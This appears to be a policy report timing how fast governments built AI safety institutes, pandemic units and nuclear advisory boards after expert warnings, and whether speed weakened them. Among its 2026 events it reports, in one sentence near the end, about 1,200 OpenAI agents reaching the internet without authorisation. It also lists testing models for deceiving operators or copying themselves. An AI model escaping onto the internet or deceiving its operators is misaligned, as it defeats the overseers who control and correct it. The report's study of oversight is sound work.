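# From expert warning to government body: how fast AI safety institutes, pandemic units and nuclear advisory boards were built, and what the speed cost

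## Warnings, new institutions and what can be lost between them

When scientists warn that a technology or a disease could cause a catastrophe, governments sometimes create a committee, office or institute whose staff study the danger, advise ministers and, in a few cases, give orders. The United States did this for atomic energy in the 1940s. Several governments did it for epidemics after the SARS and Covid-19 outbreaks, and since 2023 Britain, the United States, Japan and others have done it for advanced artificial intelligence. The founders are often in a hurry because they believe the danger is close. Within weeks or months they decide what the body may look into, who will work there and whether anyone has to let its staff in, and those decisions can outlive the emergency by decades. The time from warning to working institution can partly be measured in days, but it is harder to judge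 whether haste left the institutions unable to see or stop things they could have if they had been founded more slowly.

In this report, a warning is a dated statement, public or private, in which recognised experts tell the state that a risk could be catastrophic and that the state should act. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about uranium bombs is the classic case. *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that in November 2026 more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement about the risks that the AI company Anthropic was taking (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Center, a nonprofit, led the effort. The count of time from warning to government body starts with such a statement only if it also asks governments to act.

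This section measures three intervals, each in days from the date of the warning. Time to announcement ends when the government announces a new body. Time to first work ends when the body holds its first meeting, runs its first test or issues its first report. Time to binding powers ends when the body can legally compel someone to do something. Some bodies never get such powers, and for them the count gives only a minimum. The starting date is a judgement, because experts rarely warn only once. Counting from the first obscure memorandum makes a state look years slower than counting from the letter that reached its leader.

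### Three families of bodies

Nuclear advisory boards came first. The main American example is the General Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme after the war. The Act limited its advice to "scientific and technical matters relating to materials, production, and research and development" (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946). The President appointed the nine members from civilian life, and they had to meet at least four times a year. In *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952), the members, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, noted that the Act said little else about their work and did not specify how they were to get information or choose which issues to take up.

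Pandemic preparedness units plan for outbreaks, watch for new pathogens and coordinate the ministries that would have to respond. Canada founded its Public Health Agency after SARS, the European Union founded its Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority during Covid-19, and the US Congress passed a law creating the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. These units are most useful if they are staffed when no epidemic is in sight, but that is also when governments lose interest in funding them.

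AI safety institutes are the newest of the three kinds of institution. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) describe the British, American and Japanese ones as technical government institutions with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. AISI here means the British institute, which grew out of a government taskforce in November 2023. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note added to its *Fourth progress report*, and is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

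Its American counterpart, called "the US centre" here, has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST (2025), the federal standards agency that houses it, told its advisers. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's new official term for AI, which TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* covered in September.

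Araujo and colleagues leave the EU AI Office out of their first wave because its mandate is much broader and stronger. The office is the department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

### Finding out and compelling

The British government set up AISI to evaluate AI systems, not to enforce rules, much as a laboratory might measure lead in drinking water without being able to order the water company to replace its pipes. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the paper that founded it, describes an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties and states that it "does not constitute a pass/fail test". The institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions about release.

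A regulator could use the same test results differently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a scheme in which companies share their safety tests, independent testers such as the AI safety institutes are then brought in, and a regulator finally decides whether a risky model may be released. If the results were poor, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Without such a regulator, as in Britain, a bad result is only information, and the developer can disagree with it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments of safety differ.

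Even inspection can require legal powers, because an evaluator with no right of entry sees only what the owner chooses to show, however good its scientists are.

An advisory body may recommend but cannot order. A body can exist by statute without having statutory powers, which are granted by a legislature and which a minister cannot withdraw alone. Congress, for example, put the General Advisory Committee into law in 1946 and repealed the clause in 1977, as Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012) records, and in all that time the committee could only advise. In reply to an earlier parliamentary committee, the UK government promised to place AISI on a statutory footing, but SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* gives the purpose as strengthening the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. Even if the government had kept that promise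 in full, AISI might have had no right to demand a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI as of November 2026.

### Frontier models and tests before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. At the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, governments defined the frontier as models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", so the boundary moves with every major release. The UK government called the term contested and extended AISI's scope to narrow systems with high potential for harm. A moving definition helps a body founded in haste, because nobody has to amend its founding paper each time a stronger model appears.

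Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a model by outsiders before its developer releases it. The British and American institutes did this jointly in 2024 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, two tests that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites as examples of voluntary cooperation. The founding plan for AISI named four things to test:

- whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon;
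- what harm it might do to society, for instance through manipulation or bias;
- how well its safeguards stand up to attack;
- whether it could slip out of human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

A company can deploy a new model internally long before releasing it to the public, so a test timed to the public release comes too late for anything that happens during internal use. The Commons committee lists weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment among ten gaps in the British system.

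### Mandate, staff and access

Of all the choices that founders make, three recur in every family.

A mandate is the written statement of what a body is for and what it may examine. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the US centre's current mandate, which directs its evaluations towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Years later, a body with that mandate may struggle to justify studying a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated.

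Staffing covers how many people work for a body, where they come from and who can remove them. According to SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), the White House pandemic office had 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026, which is too few to do much preparing, whatever their legal powers.

An access agreement sets the terms on which a body may inspect a laboratory, a plant or an AI model. AISI's agreement depends on goodwill, and in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews; AISI regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

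These choices affect one another. The AI Security Institute describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government", and many of its more than 100 technical staff come from industry laboratories. Their background helps the institute win developers' cooperation, but it also adds to the worry about capture, meaning that officials come to see things as the companies they examine do. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, calls this particularly tricky because the institutes need good relations with the companies to get access to their models. A legal right of access would make the institutes less dependent on those relations, but it would not supply the expertise.

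### When a weakness counts as a cost of speed

Every public body has weaknesses, and it is tempting to blame the ones in a quickly built body on the quickness. A weakness counts here as a cost of speed only if it meets three conditions:

1. An alternative was available, or someone had proposed one.
2. Records show that the founders dropped it for lack of time.
3. A later event shows something that the body could not examine or enforce.

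The first condition avoids blaming founders for failing to do what nobody then knew how to do. The second matters most, because it separates founders who wanted a stronger body but ran out of time from those who never wanted one. The third excludes weaknesses that exist only on paper.

AISI's lack of any legal right to see a model illustrates the test. An alternative was available in 2023, because the EU had been designing an institution to govern AI since 2021. The 17 days in the autumn of 2026 later exposed the weakness. Two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly, members of Parliament had voiced concern over press reports that AISI could not get some models for the testing agreed at Bletchley. But the evidence does not meet the second condition. In the founding paper, ministers presented a non-regulating institute as a complement to an approach to regulation that they had already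 published, and gave no sign that they had wanted legal powers but run short of time. On that evidence, the gap is real and harmful, but speed did not cause it.

The test is more likely to miss a real cost of speed than to find a false one, so a verdict of "not shown" does not establish that there was no cost. Officials seldom record that they dropped a good idea to meet a minister's deadline for an announcement. If a body never learns of a hidden model or plant, there is no event that could meet the third condition. The AI institutes have also had only three years in which anything could go wrong.

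### Other reasons why a body may be weak

Political opponents who cannot prevent a new agency can still bargain away its powers, and scholars of bureaucracy have built theories on that observation. A long fight can also delay the agency's founding. Congress spent much of 1946 arguing over whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy before it passed the Atomic Energy Act.

Deliberate policy is another explanation, and for the AI institutes the evidence for it is strong. "We're not going to regulate it," Lutnick said of AI models in May 2025, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Some who favour new law also want the institutes that test models kept out of enforcement. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow bill on frontier AI safety but argues that regulatory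 duties would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body.

Commercial or official secrecy can keep a body from examining what it needs to, however quickly or slowly it was founded. Developers guard their intellectual property, and governments guard what they know about weapons. Secrecy can also hide the resulting damage from outsiders. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the US centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, which makes it hard to tell from outside what the centre has been unable to examine.

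These explanations can combine with haste. Founders short of time may accept a voluntary arrangement as a stopgap, and a later government may choose to keep it. A government can close a gap caused only by haste once the rush is over, so the longer the gap stays open in calm years, the less the original rush explains it.

### Evidence in place of an experiment

It is hard to measure how speed affects a new body, because there are few cases and nobody can randomly assign similar governments facing the same danger to build quickly or slowly. No such experiment has happened by accident either. Governments also hurry most when they are most frightened, and frightened governments tend to spend more and attract better people, so a quickly built body may do well in spite of its speed. Nor are the cases independent. Araujo and colleagues trace the American and Japanese institutes to the same British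 process that led to the Bletchley summit, so a flaw common to all three might come from one decision that was copied twice. Finally, where no government acted on a warning, there is no body to study.

Several weaker kinds of evidence have to replace the experiment. Dated chronologies give the intervals but not the causes. Archives are the best source for the second condition, because minutes and letters can show what people discarded and why, but they open late. British government papers normally reach the National Archives after twenty years, so those on AISI's founding should appear in the 2040s. Until then, its founding documents show what ministers chose but rarely what they turned down. Budgets and staff lists reveal decline that a mandate conceals. Public inquiries and audits can question the officials involved while they still remember, but usually follow a disaster, when every earlier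 choice looks worse than it did at the time. Recorded refusals of access are direct evidence on the third condition, though a successful concealment leaves no record. Comparative studies cover many agencies and can partly separate haste from politics, but they measure both crudely.

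## Dated chronologies: how long each warning took to produce an institution

Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to President Roosevelt, brought him Einstein's letter on 11 October 1939. A small committee of officials, military officers and physicists held its first meeting on uranium ten days later, 80 days after the letter's date of 2 August. The physicist Enrico Fermi had told naval officers in Washington in March 1939 that uranium might yield a powerful explosive, and the committee met about seven months after that warning.

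To keep the cases comparable, each interval in the table starts on the day the experts signed or published their warning, even if no one acted on it for weeks. The intervals are in days, with the end date in brackets.

| Warning | Body | Time to announcement | Time to first work | Time to binding powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, 2 Aug 1939 | Advisory Committee on Uranium (US) | 78 (19 Oct 1939, Roosevelt's reply) | 80 (21 Oct 1939) | never |
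| Frisch–Peierls memorandum, March 1940 | MAUD Committee (UK) | secret | 10 to 40 (10 April 1940) | never |
| Franck report, 11 June 1945 | Atomic Energy Commission (US) | 114 (3 Oct 1945) | 569 (1 Jan 1947) | 569 (1 Jan 1947) |
| Franck report, 11 June 1945 | UN Atomic Energy Commission | 157 (15 Nov 1945) | 368 (14 June 1946) | never |
| "Atoms for Peace" speech, 8 Dec 1953 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 0 | 1,393 (1 Oct 1957) | only over states that consent |
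| Berg letter, 26 July 1974 | Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (US) | 73 (7 Oct 1974) | 217 (28 Feb 1975) | never |
| Naylor report, 7 Oct 2003 | Public Health Agency of Canada | 118 (2 Feb 2004) | 353 (24 Sept 2004) | founding statute after 1,165 (15 Dec 2006) |
| Exercise Cygnus, 18–20 Oct 2016 | Pandemic Flu Readiness Board (UK) | no public announcement | about five months (spring 2017) | never |
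| Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | Taskforce that became AISI (UK) | −9 (13 March 2023) | 169 (7 Sept 2023) | none after 1,354 |
| Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | The US centre | 224 (1 Nov 2023) | 492 (26 July 2024) | none after 1,354 |
| Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | EU AI Office | 308 (24 Jan 2024) | 558 (30 Sept 2024) | 1,229 (2 Aug 2026) |
| "Intelligence explosion" paper, 28 Sept 2026 | Super Intelligence Force (US) | 6 (4 Oct 2026) | 17 (15 Oct 2026) | none so far |
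| AISI's letter to the Prime Minister, 29 Nov 2026 | Cabinet committee on AI (UK) | 1 (30 Nov 2026) | not public | none so far |

The open counts run to 5 December 2026. The counts to first work end at different kinds of event, because the bodies began differently. For the IAEA, the event is the opening of the first General Conference, two months after its statute came into force. For the US centre it is the first draft guidance, and for the EU AI Office it is the first plenary on a code of practice for general-purpose models.

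Two of the starting points fit the definition of a warning badly. Eisenhower was a head of government, and he proposed the IAEA in the same speech that starts the count, so the interval of zero is uninformative. A panel of consultants under Oppenheimer had reported to the State Department on the arms race in January 1953, and counting from that report to the speech gives about eleven months. Exercise Cygnus was a three-day simulation in which British officials and health staff rehearsed for an influenza pandemic. It belongs in the table because ministers acted on the problems it exposed.

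The Franck report appears twice because it recommended something different from what Congress built. Written by a group of Chicago scientists under the chemist and physicist James Franck, it argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan and for international control of the weapon. The UN commission is therefore closer to what the report recommended, while the American commission grew out of planning already under way. The Interim Committee, a War Department committee on the bomb, had been discussing post-war legislation since May 1945, a month before Franck's group finished writing.

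The quick cases differ from the slow ones mostly in the legal form of the body. A president, a minister or an agency head created every body that started work within a year of its warning. Where founders needed a statute or a treaty, the wait was 558 days for the EU AI Office, 569 for the American Atomic Energy Commission and 1,393 for the IAEA. Only two bodies in the table gained compulsory powers over companies or individuals, and both got them from legislatures. The US centre is an exception, because the Commerce Department could create it without Congress, but the centre still took 492 days to publish its first draft guidance.

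The shortest nuclear intervals are also poor models for a safety body. Einstein warned that Germany might build a bomb, and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a few pounds of uranium-235 would be enough for one. The committees set up in response had to find out whether their own side could build a bomb first. A government at war, or expecting to be, needs little persuasion to study a weapon, and neither committee had to ask a private company for anything the company wanted to withhold.

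### The British taskforce and the choice of a starting date

The minus sign in the British row needs explaining because the usual chronology doesn't have one. On 24 April 2023, 33 days after the pause letter, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became AISI. Foundation models are large AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that can serve many purposes. The press immediately linked the announcement to the letter. IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* opened with Elon Musk and the proposal for a pause.

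Britain announced its taskforce nine days before the pause letter appeared. The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, describes the taskforce as announced the month before in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of Britain's foreign and defence policy. *How Refreshing?*, an assessment by the defence think tank RUSI, dates the Refresh to 13 March 2023. In April, ministers announced the taskforce's funding. Treating that April announcement as the response to the letter makes Britain appear to have acted in about a month, far faster than the United States or the European Union.

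So neither of the two famous statements of 2023 can have led to the taskforce. The pause letter, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also wanted new regulators dedicated to AI. The Statement on AI Risk of 30 May, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, is a single sentence. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They named no government and asked for no institution, so under a strict reading of the definition the statement is not a warning to the state.

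Other starting dates are available. On 25 January 2023 two Oxford researchers, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Osborne compared the danger with that of nuclear weapons. This was a public warning, by experts, to a committee of the legislature, and it came before the taskforce. In January 2015 thousands of researchers had signed an earlier open letter from the Future of Life Institute, though it mainly called for more research on making AI safe and beneficial. The same British institution looks entirely different from each of these dates:

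| Clock starts with | Days to the taskforce (13 March 2023) | Days to its funding (24 April 2023) | Days to the announcement of AISI (26 Oct 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter on AI research, January 2015 | about 2,980 | about 3,020 | about 3,210 |
| Evidence to the Commons committee, 25 Jan 2023 | 47 | 89 | 274 |
| Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | −9 | 33 | 218 |
| Statement on AI Risk, 30 May 2023 | −78 | −36 | 149 |

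Britain looks slow, quick or prescient depending on which row and column of the table one chooses. Even counting from the earliest sensible warning doesn't settle how fast it acted, because there is little sign that the taskforce began as a response to danger. In April 2023 ministers modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce and promised that it would build "sovereign" national capability, spread the use of safe and reliable models and start pilots in public services within six months. The CBI, Britain's main business lobby, mentioned it in a passage on supply chains as an example of better dialogue between government and industry.

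The warnings may have changed the purpose of a body that already existed. On 24 May the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they issued a joint statement that mentioned existential threats. In June he appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that April calling for a slowdown in the race towards what he called God-like AI. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak spoke of British leadership in AI safety. The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament.

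If the event to explain is this turn towards safety, the pause letter is again a possible cause. The interval is then somewhere between 63 days, counting to the May meeting, and 169, counting to the new name. The Statement on AI Risk is a weaker candidate because Sunak and the companies had already referred to existential threats in writing six days earlier. Hogarth's appointment also suggests that warnings can work in a way that a count of days misses. A minister looking for someone to run a new body may choose one of the people who have been giving the warnings.

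The European case has a milder version of the same problem. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter, and members of the European Parliament were already drafting provisions for an AI office in the spring of 2023. The powers that began on 2 August 2026 took 1,929 days from the Commission's proposal, compared with 1,229 from the letter. ChatGPT and the alarm that followed it did not start the process, but they probably affected how the Act treats general-purpose models, which the original proposal had hardly considered.

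Britain still has no binding powers, whichever of these dates one counts from. On 8 January 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords complained that ministers had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models and then stalled (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### Recombinant DNA: a warning that asked for its own committee

The clearest link between a warning and an institution comes from biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA that bacteria would then copy. Some of them worried about putting genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned roughly this experiment but postponed it after colleagues objected.

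In the summer of 1973, participants at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small closed meetings for researchers, voted to raise the worry with the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published a letter in *Science* that September asking the Academy to set up a study committee. The Academy asked Berg to lead it. His group met in April 1974, and on 26 July *Science* published its letter, signed by eleven scientists, including James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer.

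The Berg letter asked scientists everywhere to hold off voluntarily from experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and from those that would link bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. It asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, to consider at once setting up an advisory committee to oversee research into the hazards, find ways to stop the new molecules spreading and write guidelines for laboratories. It also proposed an international meeting early the next year.

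"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", published in Science on 26 July 1974, included requests for an advisory committee and guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and for an international meeting of scientists. The committee's charter dates from 7 October 1974, 73 days after publication. The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975, and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met in San Francisco the next day. Writing the rules took another sixteen months. Critics thought a July 1975 draft was laxer than what scientists had agreed at Asilomar, so the committee tightened it in December. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the final guidelines on 23 June. The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, required weakened strains of bacteria for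 riskier work and banned a handful of experiments.

The guidelines came 698 days after the 1974 Berg letter and just over a thousand days after the 1973 Singer–Söll letter. The committee appeared 73 days after the Berg letter and 381 days after the Singer–Söll letter. The difference is smaller than in the AI case, and it arises because the Singer–Söll letter asked an academy to consider the problem, whereas the Berg letter asked an agency to act.

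The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research. Scientists with NIH grants had to follow them or risk losing the money, and other federal agencies adopted them for their own grants. Genentech, the first firm built on the new technique, had been founded in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing laws did not cover all research using the technique and recommended a new one. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 and 1978, but Congress passed none of them. In 1980 the NIH offered companies a voluntary compliance scheme.

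The evidence suggests that haste did not cause the gap in coverage. In 1974 nobody was selling products made with recombinant DNA, so a committee attached to the main funder covered nearly all the American work. The scientists had not asked for a statute and then settled for less because time was short. When officials did propose one, they had years to get it through Congress. Congress lost interest after researchers lobbied hard against the proposal and new evidence suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too feeble to survive long outside the lab. The case clearly meets only one of the three conditions for a cost of speed, the existence of an alternative, and only from 1977.

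Britain is a partial comparison because it responded to the same letter more slowly. A working party began considering the experiments in 1974, a second one followed, and the permanent Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group started work only around the turn of 1977, well over two years after the letter. But British controls ended up reaching further than American ones, because regulations in 1978 obliged anyone in Britain who planned such experiments, companies included, to notify the authorities first. I would not credit the extra time alone. Parliament had happened to pass a general law on health and safety at work in the same week as the Berg letter, so ministers could impose the new duty under it without another bill. American officials had no equally convenient law.

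Funding was a weak means of enforcement even over researchers the NIH funded. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients in Israel and Italy without the approvals he needed at home, and the NIH later took away some of his grants. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was eighteen, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. When the NIH then asked researchers using similar viruses for their records, they sent in nearly 700 reports of serious adverse events, fewer than 40 of which they had filed on time. The rule requiring prompt reports came more than 15 years after the committee's founding charter, so the speed with which the committee was set up in 1974 can hardly explain the failure to report on time.

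### Warnings that produced no body, or one that failed

A table of institutions leaves out the warnings that never produced one. The nearest thing to a failure in it is the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created the commission in its first resolution, on 24 January 1946, and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. At the opening session in June, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities and could punish violators without any veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls later. The United States would not give up its bombs before inspection was in place, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspection while only the Americans had bombs. The commission stopped meeting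 in 1949, and the Assembly dissolved it in January 1952. Its first session came about a year after the Franck report, which is quick for a body with members on both sides of the early Cold War, but there is no convincing account of how a slower start would have brought the two sides closer.

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of political leaders and health experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, published *A World at Risk*. The Board warned of a fast-moving respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It asked heads of government to spend money on preparedness and to give one senior official in each country authority over it. The WHO declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, 134 days after the report. Hardly any government could have built and staffed a new body in that time. In the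 table, only the two uranium committees and the Super Intelligence Force clearly started work faster. The Board's warning was good but came too late for a new institution to help, though stockpiles and plans might still have helped.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* counted more than 850 signatories early on, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) reported an unusual political mix among them. By 5 December 2026, 409 days after the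 statement, no government had created a body to carry out such a ban.

A ban needs legislation or a treaty, so 409 days is too short a time to judge whether the signatories will get one. After the same interval, neither the American Atomic Energy Commission nor the IAEA had begun work. Statisticians call an unfinished case like the ban censored, meaning that the interval is known only to be longer than the time so far. Leaving censored cases out makes governments look faster than they are, but if they are counted as failures, governments may look worse than they turn out to be.

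Other appeals are harder to classify. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 has the backing of trade unions, religious groups and campaigners, who want to keep humans in charge of AI. Most of them are not recognised experts on the technology, so the declaration falls outside the definition, though it may have influenced politicians more than some documents that meet it.

### The warnings of 2026 and the official replies

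The pace changed in the summer of 2026 because many of the people giving warnings now worked for the companies building the systems. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a request for Washington's help in building the tools for a slowdown. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

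Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the warnings that other company researchers gave within the next two days. The matter reached the House of Commons when another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI posing a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* records that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI threatened national security, added that it could also help keep people safer, and noted that he had given the AI safety minister a seat at the Cabinet table.

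The most formal of the autumn warnings appeared on 28 September. More than 20 researchers, writing in a personal capacity through a programme at the University of Cambridge, argued that AI systems able to do AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark were among them. The researchers cited Anthropic figures showing that the share of its research and development work done by AI under only light human supervision had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August. They feared that AI would outrun society's ability to adapt, that humans would lose control of it and that checks on power would weaken. They wanted governments to prepare beforehand because, they wrote, "the window for action may close" once an explosion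 began.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force six days later. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force is to coordinate federal work on AI and reports to the President and his chief of staff. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter and gained a 120-day window, which closes around 12 February 2027. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the task force commissioned the President's science advisers to evaluate risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

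The task force is among the fastest bodies in the table and among the least powerful. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, and one of the leaders is building a system for laboratories to report them. But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The companies have accepted a voluntary accord, signed at the White House in September, that Trump has called "morally binding". Some of the officials in charge run agencies with real powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission, but the task force gives those agencies no new ones.

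The six-day figure also overstates the warning's effect. The White House could hardly have negotiated the accord and assembled the chief executives in response to the Cambridge paper, which had only just appeared. Coxon's resignation and *Pacing the Frontier* are more believable causes, and counting from them gives 26 and 68 days. The Cambridge paper may still have sped up the accord.

Britain responded on 30 November, when Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The new committee is meant to seize the opportunities and manage the risks, according to the Xinhua report *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会* (张, 2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

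This time the expert warning came from inside the state, from AISI, which had turned towards safety partly because of earlier warnings. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read out part of a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. AISI's experts told him that companies were now using AI to build their next models, that this seemed to be speeding up development, and that nobody knew whether development could continue without people, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

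The one-day interval is still a poor measure of speed. Xinhua reported that Burnham had spoken with AISI and the heads of several laboratories in the days before. A Prime Minister does not normally set up a Cabinet committee overnight. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote that Burnham had picked up many of the principles in a report his committee had published a fortnight earlier. The letter looks to me more like the occasion for the announcement than the reason for it.

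In late September, several world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race towards superintelligence, but the response there did not go beyond words. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" but asked for practical solutions in the institute's statement *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

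### Cause, selection and disaster

Dates can rule out a cause far more easily than they can establish one. A taskforce announced on 13 March cannot be a response to a letter of 22 March. An agency created a month after a letter may be a response to it, or to a budget cycle, a rival government's plans or an earlier memorandum that historians have not found. The recombinant DNA committee is the strongest case for a causal link because the signatories who called for it named the agency they wanted to act and described the committee's duties. They got a committee with nearly those duties.

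The choice of cases also favours short intervals. People compile chronologies by starting from a known institution and looking back for the warning that came before it. They usually stop at the most famous one, which tends to be famous because something happened soon afterwards. A better method would be to list every serious warning in a field and follow each one forward, including those that led nowhere. Nobody seems to have done this for nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI, and it would be difficult because forgotten memoranda are hard to find. Until someone does, the table can show how quickly governments acted in the cases where they did, but not how likely they are to act on a warning.

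Disasters are the largest complication in comparing these intervals. In December 1993, Canadian experts met at Lac Tremblant, Quebec, and called for a national strategy to watch for new infections. Canada did not get a public health agency for nearly eleven years. SARS arrived in early 2003 and killed 44 people in Canada. The Naylor report, written by a panel the government appointed because of the outbreak, led to the agency in less than a year. Because the epidemic made the difference, the 353 days in the table measure how fast Canada responded to SARS more than how fast it responded to the report.

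Events also pushed along several other warnings in the table. Germany invaded Poland after Einstein's letter was written but before it was delivered. Hiroshima came 56 days after the Franck report, and Truman asked Congress for an atomic energy commission 58 days after Hiroshima. By the time the Cambridge paper appeared, about 1,200 OpenAI agents had reached the internet without authorisation, and OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models over the episode. The recombinant DNA committee had no war, epidemic or accident to push it along, but its founders had the advantage that the people asking for restraint were also the people who would have to exercise it.

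## Archival histories: the uranium committees and the advisers of the Atomic Energy Commission

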